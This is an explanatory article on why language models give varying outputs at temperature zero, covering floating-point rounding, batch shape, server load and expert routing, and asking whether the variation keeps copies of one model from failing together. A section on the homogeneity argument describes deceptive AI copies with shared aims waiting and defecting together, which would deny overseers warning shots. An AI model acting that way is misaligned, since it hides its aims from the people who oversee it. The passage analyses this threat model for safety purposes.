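# Why language models vary at temperature zero, and whether the variation stops copies of one model from failing together

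## Greedy decoding and the worry about identical copies

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, scores every token that could come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and spaces. The model usually draws at random from the likelier tokens, which is why a chatbot can answer the same question in two different ways. On many models, developers have been able to turn off the random draw and take the highest-scoring token every time. This setting is called temperature zero, and in theory it makes a model give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt.

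In practice, the same prompt at temperature zero sometimes yields different answers. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* warned developers about this when Gemini 1.5 models were current, describing responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic", with some small variation still possible. This variation is a nuisance for anyone debugging software, and it also bears on a safety question. A company can run many copies of one model at once, and copies that always behave alike will also fail alike. If the accidental variation made them fail on different occasions, it would protect against simultaneous failure without anyone having to build a safeguard.

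### From a prompt to a token

In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through an example small enough to check by hand. An agent is a model whose output another program turns into actions, such as a database lookup or a refund. The agent in the example handles customer support. Its context is three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please", and the next token can be any of four, each naming an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. A real model has a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and would need several to spell out one action, but it would choose each token by the same steps.

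First the model condenses the context into a list of numbers. In the toy model, the list is 1.0 and 0.5. Each candidate token has its own list of the same length and a constant, all fixed during training. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds the constant. "Look up the order" has the list 2.0 and 1.0 and the constant 0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking and −1.0 for denying. These raw scores are called logits, and the difference between the top two, 1.15 in this case, is the logit gap.

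Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, which gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each result by their sum, 19.125. The probabilities are 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating, 14.2% for asking and 1.9% for denying.

A sampling decoder picks the next token by laying the four probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and drawing a number in that range from a random-number generator. A draw of 0.70 falls between 0.637 and 0.839, the stretch for escalating, so the agent escalates the case even though looking up the order was three times as likely. The decoder then appends the chosen token to the context, and the computation repeats for the next one.

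### What temperature does

Temperature is a number, *T*, by which the decoder divides every logit before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token *i* and pᵢ is its probability. Hydari and Iqbal calculate the probabilities for three temperatures. Squaring the probabilities in each row and adding them gives the chance that two separate draws pick the same token, which matters for copies of a model.

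| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 76% |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Temperature changes how strongly the model favours the leading token, but not how the tokens are ranked. The leading token is exp(gap / T) times as likely as the runner-up, so with a logit gap of 1.15 the odds are about 3 to 1 at temperature 1, about 10 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and close to 99,000 to 1 at temperature 0.1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The usual implementation also settles exact ties by a fixed rule rather than at random, typically choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

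Nothing else in the computation is random either. Some training methods add noise, for example by setting some of a network's internal values to zero at random, but engineers normally turn that off once a model is in use. The remaining computation is a long series of multiplications, additions and similar operations on fixed numbers, so the same prompt should produce the same logits.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, however small its lead. It picks the first token whether the top two logits are 2.5 and 1.35 or 2.5 and 2.4999. Almost any small disturbance to the scores would leave the choice unchanged in the first case, but a disturbance of 0.0002 is enough to change it in the second. Rounding error in computer arithmetic produces disturbances of this general kind.

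By late 2026, the companies behind the leading models have largely withdrawn the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* has developers leave temperature out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires them to remove it unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists temperature among the deprecated parameters to remove, and according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a custom value has no effect on that earlier model. People who run a model on their own machines can still choose the temperature, and the *Sampling parameters* page for one engine they can use defines temperature 0.0 as greedy. Temperature zero is still the cleanest case to study because it involves no random draw, so any difference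 between two runs must have another cause.

### One set of weights, many copies

Training a model produces a fixed set of numbers, its weights, which a company can duplicate exactly, as it can any file. If it loads them onto a hundred machines, it has a hundred running instances, or copies, of the model. Copies do not share a conversation. One may be drafting a contract while another sorts a mailbox, and they cannot communicate unless somebody builds a channel between them.

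Hydari and Iqbal explain when two copies of a model will match token for token. Suppose both have the same weights, the same rules for splitting text into tokens, the same decoding settings and the same context. If equal contexts give equal logits, greedy decoding picks the same token in both. Each copy appends that token, so the contexts remain equal and every later token matches too. The same reasoning covers sampling if the copies also use identically seeded random-number generators. Their tutorial includes scripts that load GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, twice on an ordinary processor, where the two copies should produce identical text. The argument depends on equal contexts giving equal logits, and Hydari and Iqbal state that this may not hold in a deployed service, where the numerical conditions can differ from one request to the next.

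The induction holds whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a hundred human clerks each mishandle one case in a hundred, each for different reasons. About one of them will get a given case wrong, and colleagues can catch the mistake. A hundred copies of one model with the same error rate would all get the same one case in a hundred wrong, so no copy would have a correct answer that could expose the mistake.

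Identical contexts are uncommon in ordinary chat, because users phrase things differently and have different histories, but they do occur. A developer may put one question to five copies and take a majority vote, which is pointless if all five always give the same answer. An attacker who has found a prompt that gets a model to do something harmful can send it to as many copies as they can reach. If the copies are deterministic and their contexts are otherwise identical, the prompt will work on all of them.

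### The homogeneity argument

Evan Hubinger raised a broader form of this worry in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI grows from a useful tool into something that transforms the world. Most writing about takeoff had dealt with its speed. Hubinger argued that how similar the AI systems in use would be mattered more, above all how similar they would be in alignment, meaning whether they pursue what their developers intended.

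Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be very similar, mostly for economic reasons. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and will find that cheaper than training a new system for each use. Most other organisations will buy or license a copy for the same reason. The few that compete, perhaps a state that will not rely on a foreign system, could lose so much from a failed training run that they will probably imitate the method that already worked. If developers use the first system to help build its successors, those are likely to inherit its alignment, whether good or bad.

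If that is right, aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side. Hubinger also concluded that warning shots, meaning early and limited failures that alert people to a danger, would be less likely. A single deceptive system that expects its developers to replace it with one that has different aims might act against them too soon and expose itself. Many deceptive systems with shared aims would have less reason to hurry. They could wait for a good moment and act together, and by then it might be too late to recover.

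A commenter objected that Hubinger had treated several variables as one. Systems might well share their algorithms but differ in the data that developers use for fine-tuning, the extra training that fits a general model to a particular job. Developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3 differently for different tasks. If alignment depends on that extra training, similar algorithms do not guarantee similar alignment, so the commenter advised always specifying in what respect the systems are supposed to be homogeneous. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because fitting a sufficiently general system to a task only directs it toward something it can already do and should not change whether it is aligned.

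That dispute is hard to settle in the abstract. It matters a good deal for models from different companies or for different specialised versions of one model, but much less for plain copies. Two instances with the same weights have been through the same fine-tuning, so the commenter's source of difference is absent. The advice about wording still applies to them, however. Copies are homogeneous in weights by definition, but they may not be homogeneous in behaviour if temperature zero is not fully deterministic.

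Hubinger's warning about simultaneous defection depends on systems having aims of their own and being able to time their actions. The argument from greedy decoding depends on neither, because copies that compute the same function on the same input will produce the same harmful output without any plan or contact between them.

### The hope in four steps

One might hope, though, that the accidental variation at temperature zero already makes copies less likely to fail together. The argument for this has four steps.

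1. Copies that receive the same prompt at temperature zero do not always produce the same output.
2. The variation reaches harmful behaviour and not only wording, so that one copy sometimes does the harmful thing where another does not.
3. The variation is independent between copies: knowing that one copy failed on a prompt does not help to predict whether another will fail on it.
4. Independence makes it less likely that many copies do harm at once.

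The argument needs all four, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for the rest. Two responses can share hardly a sentence and still both be refusals. Hydari and Iqbal make this distinction for agents, separating differences in surface form from differences in action. Their example of a small change with large effects is a database query that asks for customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but the agent goes on to work with a different set of customers. Only experiments can show how often accidental variation changes tokens like those and how often it merely swaps one synonym for another.

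Variation in outputs does not guarantee that copies fail independently. Outputs could vary a great deal from day to day while all the copies running on a given day varied together, and this variation would not prevent a joint failure. Copies can also fall between always failing together and failing independently, so the question should be answered with a measure, outcome correlation, rather than a yes or no.

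Independence would help if copies had it, and showing this takes little more than arithmetic. Suppose that denying the refund in the toy example is the harmful action. At temperature 1, a copy takes it about once in 52 tries. Two copies that draw independently both take it about once in 2,700 tries, whereas two copies that always match both take it about once in 52, as often as one copy alone. The difference grows quickly with more copies. But the independence in that calculation comes from deliberate random draws, which greedy decoding doesn't make, so at temperature zero any independence would have to come from unplanned variation in arithmetic and server load. The sections below test each of the four steps.

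## How rounding error changes the chosen token

That argument starts from the fact that copies with the same prompt do not always produce the same output at temperature zero. The outputs can differ because of how computers store numbers. The sums in the refund example were exact because they used only a few short numbers. A real model adds up hundreds or thousands of products for every logit, and the chip rounds as it goes. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, so two runs of the same calculation can end with slightly different logits. At a near-tie, where the top two logits are almost equal, that difference can change the chosen token.

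### Number formats

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, a kind of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The mantissa has a fixed length, so the computer can store only certain numbers exactly and rounds every other result to the nearest of them. The gaps between these numbers are very small near zero and double at each power of two.

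Language models commonly use three number formats. FP32 takes 32 bits per number. BF16 and FP16 take 16, which halves the memory and speeds up the arithmetic, but they divide those bits differently. BF16 has as long an exponent as FP32, so it covers the same range but has few bits left for digits. FP16 covers a narrower range more precisely.

| Format | Stored mantissa bits | Grid step between 1 and 2 | Grid step between 8 and 16 |
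|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078125 | 0.0625 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0078125 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000095 |

The last column matters because the highest logits are often about that large. A BF16 logit can be 12.0 or 12.0625, but nothing in between.

### A sum that depends on its order

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0, which is exactly 1.0043. BF16 has no number between 1.0 and 1.0078125, so it rounds any result in that interval to the nearer end. The halfway point is 1.00390625.

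Suppose the computer adds the two small numbers first. It gets about 0.0043, which BF16 can hold quite accurately because its values are closely spaced near zero. Adding 1.0 gives about 1.0043, which is just past halfway between 1.0 and the next BF16 value, so it rounds up to 1.0078125.

Now suppose the addition starts from 1.0. Adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which is less than halfway to the next representable number, so it rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.0. The final answer is 1.0 because each number was too small to change the total by itself.

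Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c). FP32 gives the same answer for both orders in this example, but Yuan and colleagues also add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders, and the last digits differ even in FP32.

GPUs, the chips that run most large models, usually reduce this effect. They multiply BF16 numbers but keep the running total in FP32, and round to BF16 only at the end. Adding in a different order then changes the total by a tiny amount, which normally disappears in the final rounding. But when the total is almost exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, that tiny change determines which one it rounds to, so the stored result differs by a whole BF16 step. Later layers then work from the altered number.

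A reduction is an operation that combines many numbers into one, such as a sum. A GPU splits a long reduction into parts, computes the parts in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the reduction can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once.

### When a token flips

Let *g* be the logit gap at one step when a request runs alone. Let *g′* be the gap between the same two tokens when the request runs in a batch, the set of requests that a server processes together in one pass. The perturbation is the difference between them:

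δ = g′ − g

The token flips when *g′* = *g* + δ is negative, because the runner-up then has the higher logit. The perturbation δ must therefore be negative and larger in magnitude than the gap *g*. In the refund example the gap was 1.15, so rounding would have to lower the leader's logit by more than 1.15 relative to the runner-up's.

In principle, rounding error could lift any token above the top one, not only the runner-up. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chosen token changes exactly when rounding raises some other token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between them. If rounding moves no logit by more than ε, the top logit can fall by at most ε and another can rise by at most ε, so the chosen token cannot change where the top two logits are more than 2ε apart.

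This would explain why flips happen at near-ties, but some steps might also have unusually large errors. Du and colleagues tested this by running TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 school maths problems in both BF16 and FP16. The two outputs differed on 59 problems. The error accumulated inside the network was about the same whether or not the outputs differed, but the median gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001 at the steps where the outputs diverged and 5.9 at comparable steps where they agreed. The study compared number formats rather than batches, but the condition for a flip is the same.

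In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-0.6B, run in BF16 on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They changed the shape of the computation in three ways: batching four prompts together, padding the prompt with filler, and checking several guessed tokens in one pass. These changes produced 296 places where an output first departed from the reference, all with a gap of 0.375 or less. The median gap over all positions was 3.12. In one case, the word after "when the speed" switched from "is" to "changes" at a gap of 0.125.

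Exact ties accounted for 39% of those departures, though they occurred at only 1.5% of all positions. Ties arise because the BF16 grid is coarse. For example, BF16 stores logits of 2.5 and 2.4999 both as 2.5, and the software's tie-breaking rule then picks the token. A change of one grid step in either logit breaks the tie, possibly in favour of the other token.

Most of these swaps had little effect. Khan and R looked at 192 multiple-choice cases where the text had changed and both versions named an option. The option differed in 2 of them.

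The rule that only near-ties flip has exceptions. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five models with a deterministic reference. On four of them, whenever a flip occurred, the reference token was among the batched run's top three. On the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is trained to reason at length before answering, about a tenth of the flips involved a token from outside the top 50. Small rounding differences cannot easily explain such a large jump, so on a model like this the rule is only a strong tendency.

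### Counting flips by the size of the gap

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) give the most detailed measurement of where flips occur. They ran fixed-length passages of text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and had it score the next token at every position. They ran each passage twice alone and then once in a batch of 32. The second solo run was an identity control, because if it had differed from the first, batching could not have explained whatever changed in the third.

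The identity control produced no flips at all. Batching produced 62 in 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, in FP16.

| Logit gap | Steps | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 3,139 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 11,402 | 0 |
| over 1 | 15,536 | 0 |

All the flips fell in a range that held 4.3% of the steps, and only about one in 23 of those steps flipped. This is partly because about half of all perturbations were exactly zero, and partly because a perturbation can widen a gap as well as narrow it. The largest perturbation in the run was 0.086, so a flip was possible in the second row, but none of that row's 1,158 steps had a large enough perturbation in the right direction.

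The zero in the identity control is as important for copies as the 62, because it means the hardware was not adding noise of its own. The same passage gave different results only when the conditions changed. Khan and R also found no changes in the outputs when they repeated their reference run on 60 prompts.

The 62 flips were probably measured on a Tesla T4, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, because the largest perturbation, 0.086, matches the maximum that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty give for that generation of card. On a newer Nvidia L4, the same test in FP16 gave 45 flips. The typical perturbation was almost identical on the two cards, but the largest was 0.133 on the L4.

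A GPU handles differently shaped blocks of numbers when a model reads a finished passage than when it writes an answer one token at a time, so the perturbations might differ in size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the two cases on one model. In both, only one step in a thousand had a perturbation larger than 0.25.

### Precision and accidental invariance

On the L4, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated the test in all three formats.

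| Format | Smallest non-zero perturbation | Standard deviation | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.0078125 | 0.0105 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0 |

The smallest perturbation was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are 2³ and 2¹³, which match the 3-bit and 13-bit differences in mantissa length. The match is exact because the smallest possible change in a stored number is one grid step, and the steps in the table are those for logits between 8 and 16.

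The typical perturbation is more informative, and it only partly matches the prediction. It is about 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as predicted, but only about 870 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty attribute the mismatch to the coarseness of the 16-bit formats, in which the underlying error is often smaller than one step and so either vanishes or is rounded up to a whole step. FP32 has steps small enough to show the error that actually accumulates. That error was far too small to flip any token in this test, although a longer test might have produced some flips.

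They also found that batching sometimes makes no difference at all. Using the instruction-tuned version of the same small model, in BF16 on the L4, they varied the length of the passage and the size of the batch:

- At 256 or 288 tokens, batches of 8, 16 and 32 each altered the gap at about 55% of steps.
- At 320 or 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered it at about 54% of steps, and a batch of 32 altered it nowhere.
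- At 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes altered it anywhere.

At some shapes, the GPU's software library evidently added numbers in the same order as for a single passage, though nobody had designed it to do so. A tester who happened to pick 512 tokens would conclude that the problem did not exist. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar case with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, in which the answer to one prompt changed from token 58 onwards in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. A published flip rate therefore means little without the text length and batch size.

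Apart from these special shapes, batch size had little effect. The typical perturbation varied by 3% across batch sizes from 2 to 64. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave the same standard deviation, maximum and number of flips, which suggests that the GPU added in the same order for all three. The perturbation comes from a small set of possible orders, even though it looks random. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same kind of operation on Apple's graphics hardware and got bit-identical results with and without batching, so sensitivity to the batch depends on the software and is not an unavoidable result of rounding.

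These detailed results all come from a model thousands of times smaller than some past commercial models. The flip rate does not seem to vanish as models get larger, at least in the range researchers have tested. In BF16, Chu and colleagues found rates between 0.3% and 1.3% on models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, with no steady trend. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured 1.04% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.42% on Mistral-7B, but they had compressed the weights to 4 bits, which changes the arithmetic, and they treat both figures as only indicative.

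### Which probabilities move most

Rounding error shifts token probabilities at many steps, but only some of these shifts flip the chosen token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran each of ten exam-style questions 50 times in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 alongside other questions. They compared token probabilities only up to the point where any run diverged, so that every comparison involved the same preceding text. The models had 8 to 12 billion parameters and ran in BF16 on three Nvidia GPUs and one from Huawei.

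Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The logits varied by about the same amount across the whole range, so the difference must come from the softmax conversion.

With only two candidate tokens, the leading token's probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g)), where *g* is the gap. Suppose rounding widens the gap by 0.1. If the two tokens were tied, the one that moves ahead goes from 50% to 52.5%. If the leading token already had 99%, it rises to 99.09%. The first increase is more than 25 times as large as the second.

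A large change in a token's probability does not necessarily mean that the top-ranked token is close to changing. When two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, their logits differ by about 1.39, so a disturbance of 0.1 in that gap visibly shifts the probabilities but keeps the tokens in the same order. The shift has no effect on the token chosen at temperature zero, though it slightly changes the odds of the random draw at higher temperatures.

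Fu and colleagues found similar shifts across all the models and GPUs, and across four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If that holds more widely, some models' outputs vary more often than others' mainly because those models produce more near-ties or longer answers. Fu and colleagues disagree with Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty on batch size, finding that variations grew as batches got larger. This may be because Fu and colleagues measured probabilities in batches of mixed questions rather than logit gaps at fixed lengths.

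### From one step to a whole answer

A flip rate of 0.19% sounds negligible, but an answer has many steps. If each step flips with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of *T* tokens contains at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

| Flip rate per step | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% (Qwen2.5-0.5B, FP16) | 17% | 61% | 85% |
| 0.48% (Llama-3.1-8B, BF16, maths) | 38% | 91% | 99% |
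| 1.27% (Qwen2.5-7B, BF16, code) | 72% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The first rate comes from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, and the other two come from Chu and colleagues. At the lowest rate, an answer has a 50% chance of a flip by about token 365. At the highest, it reaches the same chance by about token 54.

The formula counts answers with at least one flip because, after the first flip, the two runs have different contexts, and later differences between them may have nothing to do with rounding. For this reason, Chu and colleagues counted only steps before the first difference. When they corrected each flip as it occurred, an average of 0.9 to 2.4 corrections per answer was enough to keep the whole text identical to the reference.

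Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's results on 256 school maths problems provide a check on the formula. Their fine-tuned model had 197 mismatches in about 30,000 steps, roughly 0.65%, and its answers averaged 119 tokens. The formula predicts that 54% of answers will differ between solo and batched runs, and they measured 53.8%. For a version they trained to leave wider gaps, the formula predicts 39% and they measured 38.1%.

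That is a very good fit, but it does not show that steps are independent, and other results suggest that they are not. Near-ties depend on what the model is writing. The second half of a long word is almost certain once the first half is there, but the start of a sentence may have several good candidates. In Du and colleagues' test on TinyLlama, 33 of the 59 divergences came within the first 51 tokens of answers that could run to 256. Khan and R found a steadier pattern when their model checked several guessed tokens per pass, with 32% of outputs diverging by token 64 and 60% by token 128. A constant rate that reached 60% by token 128 would have given 37% by token 64.

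Flip rates also differ between prompts. In the same test, 41% of maths answers changed, compared with 78% of science answers, which had about twice as many near-ties. Applying one average rate to all prompts overstates how many answers will change. Suppose half of all prompts never flip and the other half flip at 1% of steps. At the average rate of 0.5%, the formula predicts a flip in 92% of 500-token answers. The true figure is just under 50%, because only half the answers can contain a flip.

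The flip rate *p* is a frequency over many steps for a particular change of conditions, so it also can't be treated as an independent probability for each copy. At any one step, with a given prompt and two given batch shapes, the token either flips or doesn't, and the identity control indicates that it will do the same next time. If a hundred copies received one prompt under only three different orders of addition, they could produce at most three different answers, however high the flip rate.

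## How server load and expert routing change the arithmetic

In practice, the number of different orders of addition used across a hundred copies of a model depends largely on their servers. A server usually processes many people's requests at once, and the GPU splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests there are and how long they are. The person who sent the prompt can't control how the sums are split and usually can't find out.

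### One request on a busy server

Suppose a refund request reaches a server that is already answering thirty other people. Each person has, in effect, a separate copy of the model, but all the copies on that server share one set of weights in memory. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache. During decoding, each pass through the model adds one token to the answer, using the cache to avoid processing the earlier text again.

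A GPU spends much of each pass fetching weights from memory, so decoding one answer at a time would leave most of its computing capacity unused. Once it has the weights, it can apply them to thirty-one answers in little more time than it needs for one, so the server extends all thirty-one in the same pass.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous batching, in which modern servers change this batch between passes. New requests join as soon as there is room, and finished ones leave without waiting for the rest. The refund request might share its first pass with thirty others, its fiftieth with twenty-six and its hundredth with forty. Some servers also split long prompts into chunks and run each chunk alongside decoding for other requests, so traffic can affect how the model processes a prompt as well as how it generates the answer.

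A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, typically divides its work differently depending on the batch size. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a chip with two processing units. If the batch holds only this row, the kernel has one unit compute *a* + *b* and the other *c* + *d*, then adds the two sums, because otherwise one unit would sit idle. If the batch holds four rows, both units have enough work, so the kernel assigns each row to a single unit, which adds the numbers from left to right.

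As in the earlier BF16 example, the two orders can give different totals. If *a* is 1.0 and the other three numbers are 0.003 each, the row sums to 1.0078125 alone and to 1.0 in the batch of four. The change comes from the number of rows in the batch, whatever the other three rows contain.

Matrix multiplication and attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens, both use splits of this kind. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reproduces attention code in which the split depends on the batch. The KV cache stores a request's context in blocks called pages, and the kernel divides those pages into groups, adds up each group and combines the results. It calculates the number of groups from the batch size and the average number of pages per request. When the average is at least 32 pages, the formula gives nine groups in a batch of 8 and five in a batch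 of 16. The kernel would add up a 36-page request in nine groups of four in the smaller batch, and in five groups of seven or eight in the larger one.

The average also depends on the other texts in the batch. If they are short enough to bring the average below 32 pages, the batch of 8 also drops to five groups. Two batches of the same size can therefore have different shapes, because the shape includes the lengths of the texts.

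That code came from a collection of kernels that AI agents had written. Bao and colleagues found that batching was relevant to 83 of these kernels, and confirmed that 19 of the 83 gave the same request different results in different batches.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how changing load affects whole answers. They ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again with six requests arriving per second, generating 512 tokens per answer. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens before diverging, and some matched to the end. This is later than the previous section's flip rate for Llama-3.1-8B would suggest, since at 0.48% per step, half the answers would differ by about token 144. The difference may be because that rate was measured on maths, or because the load here was lighter.

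### Run-to-run determinism and batch invariance

An older explanation also starts from rounding but gives a different reason why the order of addition changes. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. If each thread adds its result to a shared total when it finishes, tiny differences in timing can change the order. On this account, the same request could give different results even on a machine handling no other requests.

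The mechanism is real, but it explains little of the variation in language models. It requires an instruction called an unordered atomic addition, which Bao and colleagues describe as uncommon when a modern model generates text. Gond and colleagues state that the kernels in a language model's forward pass do not use atomic reductions at all.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published what is now the standard diagnosis, by He and colleagues. Hydari and Iqbal summarise it as saying that a kernel can be deterministic for a given input shape, but users still see varying answers because their requests land in batches of different shapes. Gond and colleagues also credit He's group with tracing the problem to kernels that add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

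The diagnosis separates two properties. A system has run-to-run determinism if the same input in the same batch shape gives bit-identical results each time. It has batch invariance if a request gets bit-identical results whatever else is in its batch. Let F(X)ᵢ be a kernel's result for the request in slot *i* of batch X. Determinism requires only that F(X)ᵢ come out the same whenever the kernel runs on X. Batch invariance requires

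F(X)ᵢ = F(X′)ⱼ

for any two batches X and X′, of any size, that hold the same request in slots *i* and *j*. Ordinary servers mostly have run-to-run determinism and lack batch invariance.

Position invariance lies between the two. A position-invariant kernel gives a request the same result in any slot of the batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. Zhao et al. and Gond et al. both classify the common operations this way, and they agree on the operations they both cover.

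| Operation | Same result in any slot? | Same result in any batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix multiplication | Yes | No |
| Normalisation (rescaling a list of numbers) | Yes | No |
| Attention, context split into groups | No | No |
| Attention, context not split | Yes | Yes |
| Adding results across GPUs in a ring | No | No |
| Adding results across GPUs in a fixed tree | Yes | Yes |

The older and newer accounts predict different results when a run is repeated under the same conditions, and the evidence favours the newer one. The identity controls in the previous section produced no flips. *Inference for Reasoning Models*, however, reports that when Qwen3-8B answered the same maths questions again with the same software, the text changed for 0.86% of them. Its experiments do not identify the cause, but the server may have grouped the questions slightly differently each time, which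 would be a batch effect.

### GPUs, software and caches

Batch size isn't the only condition that affects the order of addition. *IsoMoE* (2026) adds the type and number of GPUs, partly because different hardware rounds intermediate results differently. Spreading a model over more GPUs also means combining more partial sums. *Vosti* (2026) lists choices the serving software makes, including whether to reuse part of the KV cache or recompute it, and whether to use speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together.

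*Inference for Reasoning Models* measured two of these effects on school maths questions at temperature zero. One test replaced the software library that computes attention, and the other turned on prefix caching, which reuses stored results when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one.

| Model | Answers changed by a new attention library | Answers changed by prefix caching |
|---|---|---|
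| Qwen3-8B | 52–55% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 30.0% |

The two tests used different limits on answer length, so the columns are not directly comparable. Both effects are far larger than the 0.86% from a plain repeat.

Differences in hardware and software affect copies differently from load, because load changes from one second to the next while a machine keeps its GPU. If a company ran half its copies on one type of GPU and half on another, it would have two lasting groups, and the copies within each group could still behave alike.

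### How a rounding error can swap an expert

In the cases described so far, a rounding error could change the text only by reordering the top two tokens at the end of the computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, it can also cause an abrupt change partway through. Most layers of such a model contain many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert in the layer and selects only the top few, which saves a great deal of computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and uses 8 experts per layer for each token. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes essentially the same design in Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models.

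The layer's output is a weighted average of what the chosen experts produce:

output = Σ (Rᵢ ÷ Σ Rⱼ) × Eᵢ(x)

Here Rᵢ is the router's score for expert *i*, Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output for token *x*, and both sums run over the chosen experts only. The scores change smoothly, but an expert's contribution jumps between zero and its full weight when its score crosses the cut.

RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one computation and to experts 2 and 8 in another. The following invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the router keeps the two experts with the highest scores, and the scores are 0.500 for expert 2, 0.201 for expert 7 and 0.200 for expert 8. Each expert produces a long list of numbers, and we can assume that one entry in this list is 1 for expert 2, 3 for expert 7 and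 −2 for expert 8.

- With experts 2 and 7, the weights are 0.713 and 0.287, and the output is 0.713 × 1 + 0.287 × 3 = 1.573.
- Now let rounding exchange the two close scores, so that expert 8 has 0.201 and expert 7 has 0.200. The weights stay the same, but the output is 0.713 × 1 + 0.287 × (−2) = 0.140.

If expert 7's score had fallen by the same 0.001 but the expert had kept its place, the output would have been 1.571. The swap changed the output about 700 times as much as that drop alone would have.

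*MoE Pretraining* (2026) measures how close a router is to such a swap. It takes the score gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out, divides it by the spread of the token's scores, and counts a result below 0.01 as a near-tie. Some layers seem more fragile than others. When *Variational Routing* (2026) added negligible noise before the attention step, the choice of experts was especially unstable in a few bands of layers, including layers 5 to 8 and 28 to 31.

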